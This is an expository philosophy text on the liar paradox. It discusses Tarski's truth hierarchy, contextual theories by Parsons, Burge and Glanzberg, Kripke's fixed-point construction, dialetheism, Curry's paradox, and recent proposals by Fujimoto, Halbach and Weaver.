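A defender of the hierarchy can say that "true" and "false" carry unspoken subscripts. If someone says, "All of Nixon's utterances about Watergate are false," the subscript on "false" must be higher than the level of anything Nixon said about Watergate. But Nixon may have said that his aide Haldeman told the truth in saying that John Dean, the former White House counsel, had lied. The level of that remark depends on what Haldeman and Dean said, which the speaker usually does not know. If the speaker chooses too low a subscript, the statement fails to cover everything Nixon said. Kripke accepts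 that such a statement has a level when used normally, but he thinks that the level depends on what Nixon actually said rather than on the speaker's choice, and that the statement should be able to "seek its own level".

Sometimes no choice of subscripts would work, even for a speaker who knew everything. Suppose Dean himself makes the statement about Nixon, and Nixon says, "Everything Dean says about Watergate is false." Each means to include the other's statement. But one statement covers the other only if its "false" has the higher subscript, so at most one of them can succeed.

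Yet the facts often settle whether the two statements are true. If Dean has said something else about Watergate that is true, Nixon's sweeping statement is false, and we know this before we assess Dean's. We can then go back to Dean's statement, which is true if everything else Nixon said about Watergate was false. The possibilities, counting only their other remarks about Watergate, are:

| | Nixon's other remarks are all false | Nixon has made another true remark |
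|---|---|---|
| **Dean's other remarks are all false** | not settled | Dean's statement false, Nixon's true |
| **Dean has made another true remark** | Dean's statement true, Nixon's false | both false |

Only the top left case is a problem, because either statement could be true and the other false, and nothing determines which is true. In the other three cases an ordinary listener can work out the answer, even though no assignment of Tarskian levels lets both men say what they mean.

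As Kripke acknowledges, fixed levels have the benefit that a sentence cannot become paradoxical because of how the facts turn out. If levels are not fixed in advance, some ordinary remarks will be paradoxical when the facts are unfavorable.

### Can context fix the level?

Charles Parsons (1974) and Tyler Burge (1979) tried to keep a hierarchy while explaining why speakers use only one word, "true". They held that the context changes during the liar argument, much as "today" refers to a different day after midnight. Parsons's paper appeared before Kripke's. Kripke calls it a possible source of the idea of unspoken subscripts, though he thinks his own theory confirms much of the paper.

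In *Burge's Contextual Theory of Truth and the Super-Liar Paradox*, Leonard illustrates Burge's version with someone in Room 399 who believes that he is in Room 398 and writes on the board, "There is no true sentence on the board in Room 399." It is the only sentence there. We seem unable to give it a truth value, so we conclude that it is not true. But then there is no true sentence on that board, as the sentence states, so it seems to be true. Burge accepts both conclusions and avoids contradiction by indexing truth to context. The sentence is not trueᵢ, where i marks the context in which we first assess it, but it is trueₖ, where k marks the wider context that we reach by reflecting on it.

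To make this work, Burge must restrict the T-schema. As Leonard reconstructs it, a sentence is trueᵢ if and only if p, provided that the sentence is "rooted" at level i, which means roughly that it has a truth value there. Leonard describes rootedness as essentially the same as Kripke's groundedness. Unlike in Tarski's hierarchy, a sentence that contains "trueᵢ" can itself be trueᵢ. Dean and Nixon could therefore speak at the same level, and their statements could have the expected values in the three settled cases of the table. This example is thus less of a problem for Burge's theory than for a strict Tarskian hierarchy, but Burge still has to explain what makes the context change.

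One explanation concerns *propositions*, the things that sentences express. Murzi and Rossi's *Reflection Principles and the Liar in Context* discusses a proposal by Parsons and Michael Glanzberg that the liar sentence expresses no true proposition in the first context but does express one in a later context, where "all propositions" covers more. Glanzberg's *A Contextual-Hierarchical Approach to Truth and the Liar Paradox* (2004) develops the formal side of this view and draws its ideas about context partly from linguistics. Murzi and Rossi use an analogy with reflection principles in arithmetic to argue that the shift between contexts has to happen. These principles resemble the step from accepting ZF to accepting that all its theorems are true. Someone who accepts a theory seems committed to taking that step, even though the theory cannot justify it.

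A more direct challenge is the "Super-Liar", the sentence "This sentence is not true at any level". If it is true at some level, then it is not true at any level, which is a contradiction. If it is not true at any level, then it is correct, and by Burge's reasoning it should be true at a higher level. Burge foresaw this objection and replied that "Our theory is a theory of 'true', not 'true at a level'". The subscripts only mark what context contributes to the word "true", and no sentence of his system can refer to all of them at once.

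Leonard answers that ordinary speakers can produce a Super-Liar without mentioning levels, by writing on the board that the sentence on the board is not true "no matter how you judge it". Burge set out to explain the ordinary word "true", so he cannot dismiss this sentence as a misuse of his notation. He could still say that "no matter how you judge it" covers only the ways of judging available in the current context. But Burge's restricted T-schema is meant to hold at every level. If no sentence can cover all levels at once, he can give examples of the schema and show its pattern, but he cannot state it as a single general truth. Tarski's hierarchy has the same limitation.

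## Is everyday language semantically closed, and is it therefore inconsistent?

Tarski could decide what to put into a formal language, so he could keep its truth predicate out of it. Everyday language already has the word "true", and speakers apply it to any sentence, including sentences that contain it. In his 1933 monograph, Tarski starts from the premise that everyday language is *universal*, meaning that whatever people can say meaningfully in any language, they can also say in this one. People can talk about sentences and their truth, so a universal language must have names for its own sentences and a truth predicate for them. Given ordinary logic, the liar paradox follows, and Tarski concludes that a universal language seems bound to be inconsistent. He doubts that anyone could define "true sentence" for everyday language, and the rest of the book is about formal languages.

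Tarski is more careful in the 1944 paper. Everyday language looks inconsistent "at first blush", but nobody knows exactly which English expressions are sentences, let alone which sentences speakers may assert. A contradiction matters only if one can assert it, so he holds that the problem of consistency "has no exact meaning" for such a language. He only guesses that a language with exact rules, resembling ours as closely as possible, would be inconsistent.

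That guess depends on what counts as a close resemblance. A precise version of English with ordinary logic and every T-sentence would be inconsistent. But a version without the T-sentence for the liar sentence might resemble English just as closely, and Tarski's 1933 argument does not rule that out.

### Does everyday language meet the conditions?

The paradox does not require a universal language, since a language could lack all the vocabulary of chemistry and still have quotation marks and the word "true". It is also unclear whether everyday language is universal at any one time. In *Truth and Proof*, Tarski describes it as continually expanding so that it can express whatever any language can. A language that has to expand does not yet express everything, and what it lacks today could include a predicate for the truth of all its present sentences. Universality would then belong to the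 whole series of stages English passes through, which could resemble Tarski's hierarchy.

One could also deny that "true" is a real predicate. Tarski discusses such a proposal, which he calls "nihilistic", following the Polish philosopher Tadeusz Kotarbiński. It allows the word only in the phrases "it is true that" and "it is not true that", which one can always delete or replace with "not". "It is true that all cats are black" then means only that all cats are black. The liar sentence becomes meaningless because it applies "true" to the name of a sentence, but many useful remarks become meaningless too. Tarski imagines a historian who finds that all the known theorems of an ancient mathematician are true on a certain reading of one term, and who conjectures that the same holds for works not yet discovered. Since nobody knows what those works contain, the historian cannot avoid "true" by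 repeating the theorems. Everyday language clearly allows this use of the word, so the proposal describes a different language.

Banning sentences that refer directly to themselves would not prevent the contradiction either. Tarski imagines a book of 100 pages with one sentence on each. Page 1 reads "The sentence printed on page 2 of this book is true", page 2 has the same sentence about page 3, and so on to page 99. Page 100 reads "The sentence printed on page 1 of this book is false". If the first sentence is true, all the others are true, including the last, which makes the first one false. If the first is false, all the others are false, including the last, which makes the first one true.

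Such cases also arise outside puzzles. Kripke repeats a story that Bertrand Russell once asked his fellow philosopher G. E. Moore whether he always told the truth. Moore said no, and Russell regarded this as the only falsehood Moore ever told. But if everything else Moore said was true, his answer was true if and only if it was false. Kripke remarks that Russell, though good at spotting paradoxes, apparently missed this one.

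Everyday language therefore has names for its sentences and a truth predicate for them. To be semantically closed, it must also let speakers assert every T-sentence, and the evidence for this is weaker. In section 17 of the 1944 paper, Tarski reports a survey he had heard about in a discussion. Only 15% of respondents agreed that "true" meant "agreeing with reality" to them, while 90% accepted the T-sentence for an everyday example such as "It is snowing". Tarski takes this to show that most people accept the classical idea of truth when it is put in plain words. The survey supports the T-schema for sentences about the weather, but it provides no evidence about the T-sentence for the liar, which the inconsistency argument needs.

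One reply is that English speakers accept all the T-sentences except the harmful ones, and Paul Horwich proposed a theory of truth along these lines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011, revised July 2026), Vann McGee showed that it cannot work as intended. There are uncountably many maximal consistent collections of T-sentences, and no mechanical procedure can list the members of any of them. A rule to keep as many T-sentences as possible therefore does not determine which ones to keep. A better rule would need some independent reason for excluding the liar.

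### Can a language be inconsistent?

Even if speakers accept every T-sentence, their language is not obviously inconsistent. A theory is inconsistent if its axioms imply a contradiction, but English has no axioms. It contains both "Snow is white" and its negation, and speakers choose which to assert. Tarski could call a language inconsistent because he used "language" more broadly. In 1944 he counted axioms and rules of inference as part of an exactly specified language, along with its vocabulary and grammar. Logicians would now call this a language together with a theory.

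For English, the nearest thing to axioms would be sentences that are guaranteed to be true by what their words mean, such as "All bachelors are unmarried". Someone might hold that the meaning of "true" guarantees the T-sentences in the same way. But Hans Herzberger argued in 1967 that no language can be inconsistent. If the meaning of a sentence consists in the conditions under which it is true, then meaning cannot guarantee the truth of a contradiction, because a contradiction is not true under any conditions. So if the T-sentences and some plain facts together imply a contradiction, the meaning of "true" does not make all the T-sentences true, however obvious they seem.

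Other philosophers keep the idea of inconsistency but apply it to what speakers accept. Charles Chihara suggested in 1979 that we accept the T-schema by convention, although it is inconsistent, and that this explains why the liar argument is so convincing. Matti Eklund developed the idea in 2002, arguing that someone who knows a language is disposed to accept certain principles, which may contradict one another. On his view, the words then mean whatever comes closest to making all the principles correct. So the T-sentence for "Snow is white" can be true even if the one for the liar is not, and no contradiction has to be true.

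Eklund's proposal avoids Herzberger's objection, but it needs evidence that accepting the liar's T-sentence is part of knowing what "true" means. People might instead accept the T-schema because it works in every case they have met, and overlook the exceptions. Someone who studies the paradox and then rejects the liar's T-sentence does not seem to have forgotten the meaning of "true". Eklund can answer that this person still feels drawn to the T-sentence but has learned to resist it. The fact that people find the paradox surprising does not favor either account, since both predict it.

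Douglas Patterson holds a related view, that speakers who understand a language are in a mental state that involves a false, inconsistent theory of truth. He then has to explain how such a theory helps people communicate successfully. In 2013, Kevin Scharp drew a more practical conclusion. He compares truth to the concept of mass before relativity, which served well for most purposes but turned out to combine incompatible principles. He proposes that careful theories should replace truth with a family of consistent concepts. Tarski likewise gave up the everyday word for scientific purposes. Scharp's proposal leaves open what the everyday word means when people go on using it.

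Graham Priest accepts the contradiction and holds that the liar sentence is both true and not true, a position called *dialetheism*. In ordinary logic a single contradiction implies every sentence, so Priest has to change the logic. The usual derivation starts from the liar sentence, L, and its negation, "not L". L implies "L or 1 = 0", which together with "not L" implies "1 = 0". Priest's logic, LP, blocks the last step. If L is both true and false, then "L or 1 = 0" is true because L is true, and "not L" is true because L is also false, but "1 = 0" is only false. Inferring B from "A or B" and "not A" can therefore lead from truths to a falsehood.

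Priest can thus keep every T-sentence and the principle that every sentence or its negation is true, but he must give up an inference that people use all the time. Some critics add that he has trouble describing ordinary sentences. On his view, calling "Snow is white" true does not rule out its also being false, and philosophers dispute whether dialetheists can express that it is *only* true.

Curry's paradox needs separate treatment because it does not involve negation. Let C be the sentence "If C is true, then 1 = 0". Suppose C is true. Then what it states holds, so 1 = 0. This shows that if C is true, then 1 = 0, which is C itself. So C is true, and 1 = 0. Allowing C to be both true and false does not block this argument if one can still infer B from A and "if A, then B".

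### Kripke's language with its own truth predicate

In 1975, Kripke showed how to construct a precise language that contains its own truth predicate and remains consistent. Tarski's theorem does not apply to this language because some of its sentences are neither true nor false. Everyday language might likewise contain its own truth predicate and be consistent.

Kripke asks us to imagine explaining the word "true" to someone who has never heard it. We tell them to call a sentence true exactly when they would assert the sentence, and to deny that it is true exactly when they would deny the sentence. The learner already asserts "Snow is white", and so learns to assert "'Snow is white' is true". At first the learner cannot judge "Some sentence printed in the *New York Daily News* of October 7, 1971, is true". But if "Snow is white" appeared in that issue, the learner can infer the sentence about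 the newspaper, and then call that sentence true as well.

The formal construction follows the same steps, starting with an ordinary language that can describe its own sentences and adding the predicate "true". At stage 0, the predicate is undefined for every sentence, but sentences without the word "true" already have their usual values. At each later stage, "true" applies to the sentences that were true at the previous stage, does not apply to those that were false, and remains undefined for the rest.

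Compound sentences need rules for parts that have no truth value. Kripke mainly uses rules from the logician Stephen Kleene. "Not A" is true if A is false, false if A is true, and otherwise undefined. "A or B" is true if either part is true, false if both are false, and otherwise undefined. So "Snow is white or the liar is true" is true at stage 0, regardless of the liar's status. A sentence that says every F is G is false if there is a counterexample, and true only if every case holds.

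The table follows some examples. A dash means that the sentence has no value.

| Sentence | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Later stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow is white. | true | true | true | true |
| "Snow is white" is true. | – | true | true | true |
| "'Snow is white' is true" is true. | – | – | true | true |
| "Snow is black" is true. | – | false | false | false |
| The liar: This sentence is not true. | – | – | – | – |

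The liar sentence could get a truth value at some stage only if it had one at the stage before. It has none at stage 0, so it never gets one.

A further stage follows all the finite ones, and there "true" applies to everything that was true at any of them. At this stage one can truly say that all the sentences in the series "Snow is white", "'Snow is white' is true" and so on are true. Tarski's hierarchy required a new truth predicate to say this, whereas Kripke's language uses the same one throughout.

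Once a sentence has a value, it keeps it, because the Kleene rules ensure that adding values elsewhere cannot change it. The number of sentences is limited, so the process eventually reaches a stage that adds no new values, which Kripke calls a *fixed point*. At a fixed point, "true" applies to exactly the true sentences of the language, including those that contain "true".

The stage at which a sentence gets its truth value depends on the facts. Suppose someone says that none of Nixon's remarks is true, and Nixon made three remarks, all false, which get their values at stages 2, 4 and 13. The statement then becomes true at stage 14. If one of the remarks had been true at stage 2, the statement would have become false at stage 3. Speakers therefore do not have to choose a level in advance, as Kripke objected that they must under Tarski's hierarchy.

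The construction also separates the liar from "This sentence is true". Neither has a value at the first fixed point. But if we begin by counting "This sentence is true" as either true or false, the process leads to another fixed point where it keeps that value. The liar has no value at any fixed point, and Kripke defines a *paradoxical* sentence as one for which this holds.

Kripke's language meets most of Tarski's conditions for semantic closure, but it is not semantically closed in Tarski's sense because some of its T-sentences cannot be truly asserted. The liar and "The liar is true" both lack a truth value. Under the Kleene rules, the T-sentence that connects them with "if and only if" lacks one too. Because the language has exact rules and resembles everyday language in many respects, it is a serious counterexample to Tarski's guess of 1944, though one can object that speakers would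 expect to be able to assert every T-sentence. Hartry Field has since added a different "if" to a language of this type to recover the missing T-sentences.

### What Kripke's language cannot express

The liar does not become true at any stage of Kripke's construction, so it seems right to conclude that the liar is not true. But we cannot truly say this in Kripke's language, because "The liar is not true" is what the liar itself states, and it has no truth value either. We can say it only in the language in which we describe the construction, which uses set theory and in which every sentence about the stages is true or false.

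Kripke doubts that a universal language is possible and concedes that "the ghost of the Tarski hierarchy" remains. He suggests that his model describes everyday language before people reflect on how "true" gets its meaning. Words such as "grounded" and "paradoxical" come from philosophers, so a model of everyday language can omit them. "Not true" is harder to leave out, since ordinary speakers who meet the liar sentence often conclude that it is not true. Kripke thinks they are then using the phrase in a sense that belongs to a later stage of the language.

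He also describes a way to allow the conclusion, which is to take the fixed point and declare "true" false of every sentence it does not already apply to. "The liar is not true" then becomes true, and every sentence is either true or false. But the liar is equivalent to that sentence, so the liar also becomes true, although the predicate "true" does not apply to it. The predicate still describes truth at the old fixed point, and defining truth for the new language requires a metalanguage.

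Some philosophers, including McGee and Scott Soames, reply that the liar's failure to be true is a further fact, which a truth predicate does not need to express. Others express this failure by saying that the liar is not *determinately* true, meaning roughly that nothing settles it as true. But then the sentence "This sentence is not determinately true" causes the same difficulty. Field responds with an infinite series of "determinately" operators, each stronger than the last. The series serves a different purpose from Tarski's subscripts, but again no single word covers every case.

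Recent work has tried to state the liar's status within classical logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a 2024 theory by Kentaro Fujimoto and Volker Halbach that has separate predicates for "true" and "determinate" and proves that the liar is not determinate. William Reinhardt and Andrew Bacon pointed out a limit of theories of this kind. Suppose a theory guarantees the T-sentence for every determinate sentence, and let D be the sentence "D is not both determinate and true". If D were determinate, its T-sentence would hold, and D would be true if and only if it was not true. So D is not determinate, and therefore not both determinate and true, which is what D states. The theory thus proves both D and that D is not determinate, so it cannot consistently add the rule that whatever it proves is determinate. According to the encyclopedia, some regard this as a new form of the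 paradox, while others see it as simply how such theories treat the liar.

### Limiting the T-schema to meaningful sentences

In *Truth and meaningfulness*, Nik Weaver (2025) questions whether the T-schema applies to the liar sentence. If a sentence is meaningless, its T-sentence is meaningless too. Weaver therefore requires Convention T only for meaningful sentences and gives axioms for "meaningful", such as that a compound sentence is meaningful if and only if all its parts are.

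Calling the liar meaningless restores the paradox. A meaningless sentence is not true, so if the liar were meaningless, we could assert that it is not true. But this assertion is the liar itself, and only meaningful sentences can be asserted, so the liar would be meaningful after all.

In classical logic, if the liar sentence is not meaningless, then it is meaningful. But if it were meaningful, its T-sentence would be assertible, and from that we could derive 0 = 1. Weaver uses intuitionistic logic, in which refuting "not A" does not by itself prove A, so he can say that the liar is not meaningless without saying that it is meaningful.

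Weaver keeps this last result from refuting the assumption that the liar is meaningful by distinguishing what is true from what is *assertible*, which for him means that reason compels us to affirm it. He accepts that a true sentence is assertible, but not the general principle that an assertible sentence is true. So from "the liar is meaningful" he concludes only that "0 = 1" would be assertible, not that 0 would equal 1. He calls the liar's meaningfulness "anomalous" and regards the question of whether the liar is true as senseless until someone settles whether it is meaningful. He reports a proof that this way of reasoning is consistent.

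Weaver thus avoids having to say that the liar is not true, which was the difficulty for Kripke. But he cannot accept the general principle that whatever we are rationally compelled to affirm is the case, even for the single sentence "0 = 1". He grants that a compelling proof of "0 = 1" would be outrageous, but says that we have no external guarantee against one. His account also fits everyday judgments of meaning less easily than Kripke's. Kripke counts a sentence as meaningful if there are circumstances in which it would make a statement, even if it does not actually make one. On this view, Moore's "no" was meaningful whether or not the rest of what he said was true.
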